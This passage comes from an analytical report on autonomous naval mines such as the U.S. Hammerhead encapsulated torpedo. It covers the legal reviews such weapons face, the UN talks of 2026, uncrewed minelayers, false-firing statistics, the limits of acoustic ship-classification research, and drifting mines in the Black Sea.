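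The directive has another gap. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it applies only to the Department of Defense and not to the CIA, the agency behind the mining of Nicaragua's harbours in 1984.

### Software that changes after approval

Reviewers approve the weapon they examined, but a navy may keep changing it afterwards. According to the ICRC, states must review a weapon again when a modification alters its function or effects. The American directive requires a new senior review only when a change is substantial enough to take the weapon outside its earlier approval. The change may be to the algorithms, mission, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures.

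A weapon can therefore need a new review even if its code has not changed. If a navy moved the illustrative capsule from the deep Atlantic to a strait full of ferries, the earlier trials would provide little evidence of how the same software would behave there.

If engineers instead add the signature of one more submarine class, the ICRC's test requires a new review because the change affects what the weapon attacks. Under the directive, the earlier approval probably covers another enemy submarine class, but it would not cover merchant ships. The ICRC's test is safer, but a navy that records new submarines every month might never finish its reviews.

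A reviewer could approve a set of signatures in advance and let the commander choose among them. The set would have to be small, because ten signatures that can be switched on or off separately allow 1,024 combinations. Some classifiers assign a sound to whichever listed signature is closest, so testing each signature alone would not be enough for them. If the commander removes a friendly class from such a list, the capsule may match that class's boats to the nearest hostile one.

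A commander with an acoustic link could change the targets after the weapons are laid, but a complete software update takes far longer to send. If engineers discover a fault while the weapons are in the water, the faulty version may keep running until the weapons shut down, so the navy needs a record of which version each capsule carries.

New American rules on software address part of the problem. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance, in effect since 8 September 2026, that requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions and teams to record the models and versions they used. These are engineering checks, so a programmer can confirm that new code works as intended without asking whether the law permits what it does.

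The Pentagon is shortening its reviews of weapons that shoot down drones. Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to a memo of 28 September reported in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. That rule would work for a long-dwell weapon only if the services treated a change in shipping traffic as material.

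### The order to rewrite the directive

*National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The memorandum also requires annual reviews to keep up with AI. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, and the 2023 text remains the safest guide to the policy on mines.

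Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written while the update was pending, argues for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". A definition of "mine" would also be useful.

The administration's other statements suggest that it wants to move faster. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy in January that would require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, implying that the department would reassess earlier restraints. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum, the White House promises faster adoption of AI, but also systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how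 the department would limit the risks if the rewrite shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgement.

*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April. The doctrine says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". When asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement is hard to reconcile with an armed influence mine, unless laying the mine counts as the critical decision.

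In 2023 Human Rights Watch asked the department to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. Congress has since legislated on both subjects in a section that covers notification of waivers and adds provisions on legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons, according to a provisional summary in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. If an encapsulated torpedo counts as a mine, it needs no waiver, so the department would have none to report.

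### The ICRC's limits on target, time and place

In its October 2025 position paper, the ICRC calls for fixed limits that the American directive lacks. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that attack people directly, and those whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would also limit other autonomous weapons' targets, duration, area and number of attacks, and the situations in which armed forces may use them.

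The ICRC holds that the user of a mine must be able to predict its effects in the actual circumstances of use, as well as what will trigger it. Those effects depend on which ships pass. The ICRC lists weapons that use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data, among those likely to be unpredictable. It is most concerned about software that can keep changing after an attack has begun. A navy could avoid that by freezing the software before laying the mine, but it would still have to explain why the weapon accepts one sound and rejects another.

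The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military objectives by nature. An anti-submarine capsule could meet this rule, but a mine set to attack tankers could not, even if tankers were supplying the enemy's fleet. A merchant ship becomes a military objective only through its use, location or purpose, and these can change while the mine is in place. The rule would have prohibited much of the American mining campaign against Japan in 1945.

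The limits on time and place are less definite. The ICRC gives no maximum duration or area, but says the risk that circumstances will change grows with both. It would allow autonomous weapons only where civilians and civilian objects are not present. An army can fence off a minefield, but a navy can only announce a danger zone and hope that every captain hears about it. Merchant ships may also cross above a capsule that attacks only submarines. It is debatable whether they count as present, but they are safe only if the torpedo reliably ignores them.

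If a person cannot supervise the weapon and switch it off in time, the ICRC requires an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with self-deactivation as a backup. Many existing mines would probably need to be replaced or rebuilt to comply.

The American directive requires a weapon to finish its attacks within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", so a commander who intended to close an ocean gap for a year could comply. This flexibility has some merit, because a limit that protects ships in a busy strait may be needlessly strict in an empty sea. But it leaves neutral crews dependent on the judgement of a commander who wants the barrier to last. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about what existing law requires, and gives this as a reason for a treaty.

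### Where the UN talks stood at the end of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules for these weapons. About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters.

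The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. States agreed to "elaborate" the instrument, which commits them to less than "negotiate" would. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

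The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations. Campaigners complained of a "watered-down mandate" and blamed Russia for much of the obstruction, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV.

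The experts' definition of an autonomous weapon will determine whether any instrument affects sea mines. The ICRC's definition includes mines. If the experts copy the American exclusion of mines, they will also have to decide whether it extends to a capsule that releases a torpedo. States that want binding rules could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without needing consensus, but it would bind the United States and Russia only if they joined. Russia has had encapsulated torpedoes in service, and the United States is developing a new one.

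## Encapsulated weapons placed by underwater vehicles, 2018 to 2026

Hammerhead, the new American encapsulated torpedo, is a moored capsule that releases a torpedo at a passing submarine, as CAPTOR did. Unlike CAPTOR, it can be laid by an uncrewed underwater vehicle. This keeps a crew out of danger, but leaves nobody on the scene to record where the weapon was placed.

### Why navies want uncrewed minelayers

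*Current and Future Mine Warfare* (Thien, 2023), a set of slides by a U.S. Navy captain, lists four reasons not to use mines: collateral damage is hard to control, mines are imprecise, someone has to clear them after the war, and the Navy had dominated the sea for 40 years. The last reason has weakened most. A navy that can sail freely rarely needs to close the sea to others, but the United States may not be able to sail freely near China.

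James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has argued that the United States needs more offensive mines to deter China and defend Taiwan. Burgess reports in *Stand-off Offensive Sea Mine Capability Needed, Former Vice Chairman Said* that he said they would matter most "if we can do it quickly after the start of the fight". Lockheed Martin and HII, defence companies that could profit from such a programme, sponsored the panel where he spoke.

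Laying mines early in a war means entering waters that the enemy still defends. Aircraft and surface ships might not survive there, and although a submarine might, sending one would risk its crew and an expensive boat. The defence analyst David Strachan writes in *An Unclear Present Danger* that uncrewed minelayers could refill existing minefields "at minimum risk". His examples are surface craft disguised as fishing boats or pleasure boats, but the argument applies equally to underwater vehicles.

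A navy that risks only a vehicle when it lays mines can more readily lay short-lived ones and replace them as they expire, which could make minefields safer for everyone else. It could also use the same vehicles to lay many more long-lived mines.

Underwater vehicles are slow, however. *From CONOPS to Kill Chains* (Strachan, 2026) reports that Guardian, made by Cellula Robotics, has a range of 5,000 kilometres and can stay submerged for 45 days. If it takes 45 days to cover that distance, it averages about 2.5 knots and would take almost 17 days to travel 1,000 nautical miles. To have mines in place as early as Winnefeld wants, a navy would have to send such a vehicle out before the war or have a ship carry it most of the way.

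### Hammerhead and its contracts

The U.S. Navy describes Hammerhead as a moored influence mine for intermediate and deep water. According to Naval Today's *US Navy orders additional Hammerhead anti-submarine mine systems* (2026), which cites Navy programme information, the mine is meant to detect, classify and engage its targets, and unmanned underwater vehicles can deploy it. The programme's purpose was to remove the need for a conventional minelayer.

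Neither source names the vehicle. One candidate is Orca, a large uncrewed submarine. The Russian news site Lenta.ru, citing Popular Mechanics, reports that the Navy had received the first of six Orcas by January 2024 and could use them to lay mines. The same article probably confuses the Hammerhead mine with the vehicle that carries it, because it describes Hammerhead as travelling to its position by itself.

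General Dynamics Mission Systems won a $92.9 million contract in 2022 to design, test and deliver Hammerhead, including prototypes. In 2024 the Navy added $20.7 million for more systems, with work due to finish in June 2026. A further $230 million in 2026 pays for work from that August to late 2028.

These awards total $343.6 million, about $68 million above the "more than $275.6 million" that the 2022 contract was supposed to reach with all its options. Naval Today does not explain the difference, but the Navy probably enlarged the order. In March 2026 it gave notice that it would modify the existing contract to increase production, without inviting other bidders, because General Dynamics is the only company that develops and makes the mine. *水下也要不對稱 美海軍將加速「錘頭鯊」反潛水雷生產*, by the Taiwanese journalist 吳 (Wu), reports this notice, citing the website Defence Blog, and says the Navy wanted the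 extra mines to meet the fleet's needs from fiscal 2027.

These reports do not make clear how many mines are on order. CAPTOR cost about $350,000 in 1985, and American consumer prices have roughly tripled since then. If Hammerhead costs the same in real terms, $230 million would buy about 220. This estimate may be too high, because 吳 says Hammerhead carries the newer Mark 54 torpedo, which could cost more than CAPTOR's Mark 46. Even 100 would be too many for an experiment, so the Navy evidently intends to put the weapon into service.

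### Where the capsule is

A ship's crew can record a satellite position when they drop a mine, but a submerged vehicle cannot receive satellite signals (Vishwakarma, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*). It has to estimate its position from its last known location, heading and speed. The estimate becomes less accurate as small sensor errors add up and currents push the vehicle off course. The vehicle can surface for a satellite fix, but an enemy may see it. It can also compare the seabed with a map, though this works badly where the bottom has few features.

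*Synchronous-Clock Range-Angle Relative Acoustic Navigation* (2021) illustrates how fast position errors can grow. Researchers tested three small vehicles that had no sonar for measuring their speed over the seabed. With a sound beacon, their position estimates were usually accurate to within about 10 metres. Without it, their errors reached 45, 120 and 210 metres in a mission that lasted at least 35 minutes. A military minelayer should have better instruments, but it may travel for days.

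The capsule can also drift as it sinks. If it takes 500 seconds to sink through 1,000 metres of water, a current of half a metre per second carries it 250 metres sideways.

Position errors of this size hardly matter to the navy laying the barrier, because 210 metres is less than 3 per cent of the 7.3 kilometres that CAPTOR's torpedo could travel. They matter far more to the crew that has to remove the capsule. The crew has to search about 310 square metres if the capsule's recorded position is accurate to within 10 metres, but about 139,000 square metres if it is accurate only to within 210 metres. A navy therefore has little military reason to pay for the accuracy that a clearance crew would need.

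A vehicle has more reason to take a position fix near neutral waters. The hypothetical review of a moored capsule left a margin of about one nautical mile for laying errors. A vehicle whose position error grew by half a per cent of the distance it travelled would use up that margin after 200 nautical miles without a fix.

The record may also be lost with the vehicle. Suppose a navy sends out 20 vehicles with five capsules each, and two never return. The navy knows where it told them to leave their ten capsules, but not whether they did so. The capsules may be in place and armed, or in two wrecks along the route. A clearance crew would have to search both the planned positions and the route.

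A vehicle could report each position before it starts home. Strachan imagines a large vehicle releasing a small one, which surfaces and transmits a message. He says Cellula and another company demonstrated this method of passing data in 2022. A list of five positions would be a very short message. A more cautious navy could keep each capsule unarmed until the report arrived, then order it to arm, but the capsule would need a receiver.

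Even with these weaknesses, uncrewed vehicles may leave better records than the bombers that mined Japan in 1945. They compare less well with submarines, whose crews normally come home with a log.

Mahtab (2026) notes in *Evolving Legalities of Post-Conflict Mine Clearance* that the law assumes the state that laid the mines can still identify, locate and remove them. A state that has lost the record of its mines still has a duty to clear them, but may be unable to.

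### Mines that travel and vehicles that wait

The U.S. Navy could already place mines at a distance from the minelayer before it began work on Hammerhead. The Mark 67 Submarine Launched Mobile Mine, first deployed in 1987, has a modified torpedo body that carries it from a submarine into shallow water. The submarine stays out of the most dangerous area, but the torpedo body makes only one trip.

In 2017, the U.S. Navy planned to have an underwater vehicle lay the Mark 68 Clandestine Delivered Mine. The vehicle could then return for more mines. According to the Navy, the Mark 68 reuses warheads from existing Mark 67s so that the fleet gets it sooner, but each Mark 68 built may use up a Mark 67.

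Lamprey, an underwater vehicle that Lockheed Martin unveiled in February 2026, could be both the carrier and the weapon. Lockheed Martin (2026) says the vehicle attaches itself to a ship or submarine, charges its batteries on the way and then operates alone. The company says Lamprey can also carry anti-submarine torpedoes, put equipment on the seabed and engage targets "on its own". Fletcher reported in Defense News that it can also loiter on the ocean floor.

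These claims come from the manufacturer, which paid to develop the vehicle, and the announcement includes no test results. Lockheed Martin's *Undersea Warfare*, a company web page, links Lamprey to Lanternfish, a U.S. Navy exercise in seabed warfare, so the Navy has probably at least seen the vehicle. "On its own" could mean that Lamprey chooses its targets, or only that it can attack without another vessel's help. The announcement does not mention a limit on how long Lamprey can stay armed or a way to shut it down.

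If the claims are true, Lamprey could lie on the seabed with its torpedoes and wait, much as Hammerhead does. It could also leave when the war ended, if someone could get an order to it. But because Lamprey moves, a clearance crew could not rely on its recorded position. It would also be harder to call a mine, so the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would be more likely to apply to it than to Hammerhead.

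*Torpedo Fired From Uncrewed Submarine For The First Time By U.S., U.K* (Trevithick, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the United States and the United Kingdom had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed submarine. A launch shows that the vehicle can carry and safely release a torpedo, but not how it would find or choose a target. An operator could order such a shot moments beforehand, while a Hammerhead releases its torpedo without a further order.

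Strachan describes two hypothetical operations that differ in whether a person takes part in the decision to attack. In the first, seabed sensors and a patrolling vehicle detect a submarine and pass the contact to a crewed aircraft, which prepares to attack it. In the second, a detachment of marines sends armed vehicles into a waterway to attack enemy ships autonomously. The first is a serious alternative to a barrier of capsules because it keeps a person in the decision and leaves no explosives on the seabed. But it depends on aircraft reaching the area, and Hammerhead would be most useful where they cannot.

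### What is public about Hammerhead

Except for the Taiwanese report, the table draws on the U.S. Navy's fact file and Naval Today's account of the programme.

| Subject | What is public | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | The mine detects, classifies and engages submarines | Whether it recognises friendly or neutral submarines, what it does with unfamiliar ones, and how often it is wrong |
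| Arming period | Nothing | The arming delay and how long the mine then stays armed |
| Remote control | A second-hand Taiwanese report says a submarine can control it | Whether the link exists, its range, and whether an order can make the mine safe |
| Shutdown | Nothing | Whether it has a timer, and whether a broken mooring disables it |

Discrimination is harder for Hammerhead than it was for CAPTOR, because Hammerhead will also have to classify large uncrewed vehicles, including those that lay it. An arming delay can protect a vehicle while it lays a new field, but a vehicle that returns to add capsules may have to pass within reach of armed ones. The Navy could set the mines to ignore its own vehicles, but they might then ignore similar enemy vehicles. It could also leave a safe lane, if it knew the capsules' positions well enough, or switch the mines off while the vehicle is there.

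Switching the mines off would require remote control. 吳 writes that Hammerhead contains a communication module and that a submarine can control the mine after it is laid, but cites no source. The claim is plausible because the Navy had earlier planned an encapsulated weapon with remote control. But the article may only be repeating those plans, and it does not establish that the mines ordered in 2026 will respond to a command to switch off.

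The military case for concealing whether Hammerhead has a shutdown timer is much weaker than the case for concealing a mine's shutdown date. An enemy could do little with the knowledge only that a timer exists, while a neutral government would learn that the Navy had at least designed the capsules to shut down.

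## Error rates over months of unattended waiting

Public accounts of Hammerhead do not include its error rate. Even a low rate would matter, because a weapon that waits for months may classify thousands of harmless vessels, and one mistake can sink a ship.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a weapon has a chance p of firing at any one harmless vessel that passes. If the passages are independent, the chance that it lets n such vessels go is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false firing is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

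Suppose 20 harmless vessels pass a hypothetical weapon every day for 180 days, making 3,600 passages. If the weapon is wrong about one vessel in 1,000, the chance of at least one false firing is about 97 per cent over the six months and passes 50 per cent within five weeks. Holding the six-month chance to 1 per cent would require an error rate of roughly one in 358,000 passages.

| Error rate per passage | False firing within 30 days | Within 90 days | Within 180 days |
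|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 45% | 83% | 97% |
| 0.01% | 6% | 16% | 30% |
| 0.001% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 0.00028% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |

Suppose that, on average, three real targets also pass in the 180 days, and the weapon detects each with a probability of 90 per cent. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it would produce an average of 2.7 correct alarms and 3.6 false ones, so 57 per cent of its alarms would be false. An encapsulated torpedo can act only on its first alarm. If targets and errors both arrive at random, that first shot has about a 57 per cent chance of being wrong, or 53 per cent if exactly three targets pass.

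Yet this weapon would classify 99.89 per cent of the 3,603 passages correctly. A weapon that never fired would score 99.92 per cent, because it would be wrong only about the three targets. Accuracy is a poor guide here because the base rate, the share of passing vessels that are real targets, is less than one in a thousand.

### Where the simple formula goes wrong

Passages are not independent. The same ferry may pass over the weapon every day, and a sensor that misreads it once will probably misread it again. Suppose 100 ships make the 3,600 passages, 36 each, and the weapon always misreads one ship in 1,000 and never misreads the rest. The average error rate is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of a false firing falls from 97 per cent to about 10 per cent, because the weapon has only 100 chances to meet a ship it misreads. If it does meet one, it fires the first time that ship passes.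 Other weapons with the same software would probably misread the same ship, so a second weapon nearby could not be relied on to catch the first one's error.

Real errors probably fall between these two cases. In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) tested software that recognises types of ship by their sound. For 77 per cent of recordings, they could correctly predict whether the software would be right, mostly from the ship's identity. Always guessing that it would be right would have worked for 62 per cent. Mistakes therefore cluster on particular ships, but the same ship can be easy to recognise one day and hard the next.

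The number of harmless passages depends heavily on where the weapon lies. *When Big Data Becomes a Curse* (Spadon, Renaud and Aravindan, 2026) compares recordings from 38 hydrophone deployments off Atlantic Canada with Automatic Identification System (AIS) signals, the radio signals in which ships report their identity and position. The share of 11-minute recordings with a reported vessel within 50 kilometres ranged from 0.49 per cent at the quietest deployment to 99.8 per cent at the busiest. If traffic over a weapon varied as much, a quiet site might have 18 harmless passages in six months instead of 3,600, and an error rate of 0.1 per cent would then give a 1.8 per cent chance of a false firing. Traffic also changes over time. At one station the share fell from 4.5 to 0.5 per cent between two seasons, and at another it changed by almost 27 percentage points, so a navy that counts ships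 before laying the weapon may have the wrong n a few months later.

The formula gives the lowest risk of false release for a weapon that attacks only submarines in deep water. If ten neutral or friendly submarines come within reach in six months, an error rate of 0.1 per cent gives a 1 per cent chance of a false release. But hostile submarines are rare there too. If the error rate is instead 5 per cent and only one hostile submarine passes, the weapon will produce on average 0.5 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so 36 per cent of its alarms will be false.

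Surface ships can be left out of the count only if the weapon almost never mistakes them for submarines. If a capsule mistakes one ship in 10,000 for a submarine, the chance of at least one false release over 3,600 ships is 30 per cent. It therefore mattered that CAPTOR's torpedo was also meant to ignore surface targets. If the torpedo independently rejects 99 of every 100 ships that the capsule misidentifies, the chance of an attack on a ship falls to about 0.4 per cent.

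### Recognising ships by sound

Civilian research gives some idea of how well software can recognise a vessel that was not in its training data. Researchers usually match hydrophone recordings with AIS reports to identify the passing ship. They convert every few seconds of sound into a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time, and train a neural network on the labelled spectrograms to classify new ones by ship type.

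In work funded by DARPA, Hashemi and colleagues used two hydrophones about 100 metres down in Canada's Strait of Georgia to collect 2,460 hours of sound from 4,218 vessels between 2016 and 2023, keeping only recordings with a single ship within two kilometres. In their main test, software sorted five-second clips into cargo ships, tankers, tugs, passenger ships and background noise. The best model was right 66.5 per cent of the time on ships that were not in its training data, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. It confused tankers and cargo ships most often.

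The same model scored 82.6 per cent when the researchers split the clips at random, which meant that recordings of one ship could appear in both training and testing. It had partly memorised individual ships instead of learning what a tanker sounds like. On an older public dataset, the same overlap raised a model's score from 42 to 89 per cent.

Some much better published scores therefore deserve little weight. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025) notes that models have passed 99 per cent on ShipsEar, a small collection of recordings made near the Spanish port of Vigo, but calls the collection a relatively straightforward test. In *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) reached an F1 score of 0.99 on ShipsEar, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and wrong answers. They warn that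 they could not check whether their training and test clips came from different recordings.

More training data improves results slowly. Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *ONCship*, assembled 4,521 hours of recordings from six Canadian stations. Adding some of these to the training data for a test with four types of ship raised their best model's score on unfamiliar ships from 68.1 to 69.4 per cent, a gain smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of different ships added about 2.5 percentage points, roughly two to three times as much as doubling the hours of sound. If that gain continued, going from 66.5 to 99 per cent would take 13 more doublings, or about 26 million ships, so most of the improvement will have to come from a better method.

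None of these scores estimates p for a weapon. Mistaking a tanker for a cargo ship is not dangerous if the weapon attacks neither. A weapon can also listen for longer than five seconds, combine several sensors and require a much closer match before it fires. The research is more useful as a warning about trials, because a careless choice of test recordings can raise a score by 10 to 48 percentage points, while a weapon near busy shipping needs an error rate far below one-thousandth of a percentage point.

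### Unfamiliar hydrophones, places and seasons

A weapon that has to spare particular friendly boats must identify individual vessels, which is harder than identifying a type of ship. Cao and colleagues trained a model on recordings of 50 known ships and tested it on other recordings of the same ships. It identified the right ship 53 per cent of the time, far better than the 2 per cent expected from guessing, but it always had to choose one of the 50 and had no option to classify a ship as unknown.

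Tyagi (2026), in *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise*, set a test closer to what a weapon would face. The software had to match a ship with an earlier passage of the same ship, without having trained on any of the ships involved. It ranked the right ship first in only 25 per cent of 96 trials. Before Tyagi removed duplicate recordings of the same passage, the apparent success rate was 16 percentage points higher. On recordings from a different network of hydrophones, the software did no better than chance with ships it had not trained on. The test was small, with only seven ships in the part on the new network. Tyagi has applied for a patent on the method, but that is little reason to doubt such unflattering results. Tyagi recommends using the software to give an analyst a shortlist, not to identify a ship.

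Tyagi could not test the effect of speed because the public recordings do not include the same ships at a range of known speeds. This is a serious gap, because a vessel sounds different at different speeds.

Changes of place and season also make it harder to tell whether any ship is near. Spadon and colleagues scored each detector by how often it rated a random recording with a reported vessel above one without, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Their main detector scored 0.661 when they split the recordings at random, 0.612 at stations absent from training, and 0.603 when they trained it on one season and tested it on the other. The low scores are weak evidence of what a good detector could do, because this one used only five simple measurements and a ship 50 kilometres away may be inaudible. The drop at unfamiliar stations is better evidence of how a change of place affects detection.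 It was about as large with a second type of model, although a third, simpler one lost only 0.010.

A weapon would also have to process more confusing sound than most of these models did. Hashemi and colleagues left out every recording with two ships close by, but in a busy strait two ships could be close by for much of the day. Background noise is a problem even with one ship. *From Continuous Deployment to Queryable Dataset* (2026) found that a vessel's sound was typically weak against the background even at its closest approach.

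### What ship recordings cannot show about submarines

A submerged submarine does not broadcast AIS, so researchers cannot use AIS to label recordings of one. Cao and colleagues list 24 labels for about 1.1 million ten-second clips, and none of them is "submarine". The label "military" covers 3,834 clips, or less than 11 hours, and does not distinguish a patrol boat from a frigate. Only 120 clips, or 20 minutes, carry the label "medical", although hospital ships are among the vessels that a weapon must never attack.

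Classifiers could do better or worse on submarines than the civilian scores suggest. Navies own better hydrophones and secret libraries of recordings, and telling a submarine from a freighter may be easier than telling a tanker from a cargo ship. But navies design submarines to be quiet. *Broadband Passive Sonar Track-Before-Detect Using Raw Acoustic Data* (2024) notes that passive sonar, which finds submarines by listening, typically works with weaker signals relative to the noise than active sonar does.

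Engineers can simulate submarines they have not recorded, but the simulation may leave out whatever makes the real boat hard to recognise. *SCTD 3.0* (2026) says that detectors trained only on simulated data often perform poorly on real measurements. It covers sonar images, not vessel noise, so it supports the concern only indirectly.

The shortage of submarines also limits what a navy can prove in trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that p, the chance of a mistake per passage, is below 0.0000028, it would need about 1.07 million independent passages without a mistake. Hashemi and colleagues have more than a million clips of ships, but if errors cluster by ship, the effective sample size is closer to 4,218, the number of ships. Even if a model identified all of those ships correctly, the result would show only that it misreads fewer than about one ship in 1,400.

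The numbers are much worse for submarines. Suppose a navy has recordings of 12 boats, chosen at random from the world's much larger fleet, that were not used to train its model. If the model classifies all 12 correctly, the navy can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the model misclassifies fewer than 22 per cent of submarines. More hours of recordings of the same 12 boats would do little to lower that limit. The navy would also have to keep every recording of those boats out of training, which would shrink an already small training set.

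### Months in the water

A sensor changes over months underwater. *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) lists sensor drift and biofouling, the growth of marine life on the sensor, among the things that affect underwater data. Growth over a hydrophone might stop it from picking up sound, so that the weapon fails to detect targets and endangers nobody. But it could also weaken some frequencies more than others. If the weapon relied on the weakened frequencies to recognise surface ships, it might begin to mistake them for submarines.

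Even a small initial error rate can become dangerous if it rises. Suppose a weapon initially fires on 0.01 per cent of the harmless vessels it meets, and it meets 600 a month. If the rate stayed the same, the chance of at least one false firing in six months would be 30 per cent. If the rate doubled every month, the chance would be 98 per cent, and about half of the expected false firings would fall in the last month. Shutting the weapon down after three months would reduce the chance to 34 per cent. The monthly doubling is only illustrative, but it shows why an average taken over a short trial can hide most of the danger.

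Recordings that would allow a partial test of ageing may already exist. One of the hydrophones that Cao and colleagues used stayed at the same Canadian station from September 2023 to September 2025. Researchers could train a model on recordings from the first months and test it on recordings from the last, though they would have to allow for changes in traffic and weather. The three experiments that Cao and colleagues published do not make this comparison. The Canadian hydrophones get power through a cable, while a weapon would have to run on a battery for all that time.

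### Refusing to fire when unsure

A designer can program the weapon to hold its fire unless its confidence in a match exceeds a threshold. Scientists who classify animals already do something similar. *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification* (2026) describes software whose average F1 score rose from 90 to 99 per cent when it classified only the 66 per cent of cases in which its confidence was high.

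Suppose a refusal rule cuts the invented weapon's error rate from 0.1 to 0.005 per cent, and its detection of real targets from 90 to 60 per cent. Over six months, it would then produce an average of 0.18 false alarms and 1.8 correct detections, so false alarms would fall from 57 to 9 per cent of all alarms. The chance of at least one false firing in that time would still be 16 per cent. The navy could add a second weapon to catch more of the targets that the first lets through, but that would also expose each harmless ship to a second risk of being hit.

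The threshold matters as much as the refusal rule. *Efficient Passive Acoustic Monitoring of Killer Whales* (2026) describes software that reports a call as "Unassigned" when its confidence is too low to name the whale's population. Its designers chose the threshold that maximized the difference between the rates of correct and false acceptances. That method is reasonable for counting whales, but it does not account for how rare real targets are. Applied to the invented weapon, it would select the version without the refusal rule (90 minus 0.1) over the version with it (60 minus 0.005), even though most of the first version's alarms are false. A weapon's threshold has to reflect the expected traffic and the harm of a wrong shot.

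Before correction, the species classifier's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of about 12 percentage points. Correction reduced the gap to between 5 and 6 points, which is still far too large to establish an error rate of a few in a million. The correction also depends on conditions staying similar, and *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things* cites large evaluations in which uncertainty estimates got worse when the data changed.

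Unfamiliar vessels are the hardest case. The usual method relies on the software giving them low confidence, but *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains that this is difficult to ensure because the range of things outside the training data is so large. The whale researchers could set their threshold using real calls that experts could not assign, but a navy may have very few recordings of submarines that its analysts could not identify.

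As well as checking the target, a weapon could check the background noise and suspend itself if the noise no longer resembled anything in its trials, resuming when the noise returned to normal. Spadon and colleagues suggest a similar check for their detectors but have not tested it. A commander has a reason to resist this safeguard, because an enemy might make noise to switch the weapon off.

Refusing to fire on a doubtful contact is still a workable default for a barrier that does not have to stop every submarine. The navy will miss some targets, but firing at the closest match would endanger neutral crews. Refusal is less attractive where one missed submarine could be disastrous, and the navy then has a stronger case for using a crewed vessel that can investigate the contact.

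A rule that the weapon holds fire when it is unsure of a target's type cannot protect a neutral submarine of a type the enemy also operates. The weapon may identify the type correctly and with high confidence, and still fire at the wrong country's submarine.

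## Mines in the Black Sea and the Strait of Hormuz, 2022 to 2026

The hypothetical weapon in those calculations stays where its owner left it, but some real mines drifted in the Black Sea after 2022. In the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, Iran may not have recorded where it laid all of its mines. Public reports describe ordinary mines in both places, not encapsulated torpedoes, so they provide little evidence of how well a weapon like Hammerhead would choose its targets, but more evidence of what happens when nobody can recall a weapon.

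### Adrift in the Black Sea

Russia closed the north-western Black Sea to commercial shipping on 24 February 2022, the day it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Both sides have allegedly used mines there since then, according to Plotnikov, and some anchored mines have broken loose and endangered ships. Neither government wants to disclose its minelaying, so he relies on brief official notices and reports of accidents. A reliable count of the ships hit by drifting mines probably won't be available until the war ends.

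The make of a drifting mine does not prove who laid it. Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia seized some Ukrainian mines after it occupied Crimea in 2014, so a Ukrainian mine could have come from either navy. Serial numbers linked mines in the Gulf to Iran in 1988 only because US forces had already captured an Iranian minelayer. Using the same method in the Black Sea would require a reliable list of the mines Russia seized.

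Under the 1907 rule, an anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. A drifting mine is not in itself evidence of a violation, because it would float the same way if its safety switch had worked, but a captain who sights one always has to treat it as live. If it explodes against a ship, the switch may have failed, the mine may never have had one, or someone may have set it adrift on purpose. Because the rules allow unanchored mines to stay live for an hour, an investigator would need to know both whether the mine was live and how it came to be drifting.

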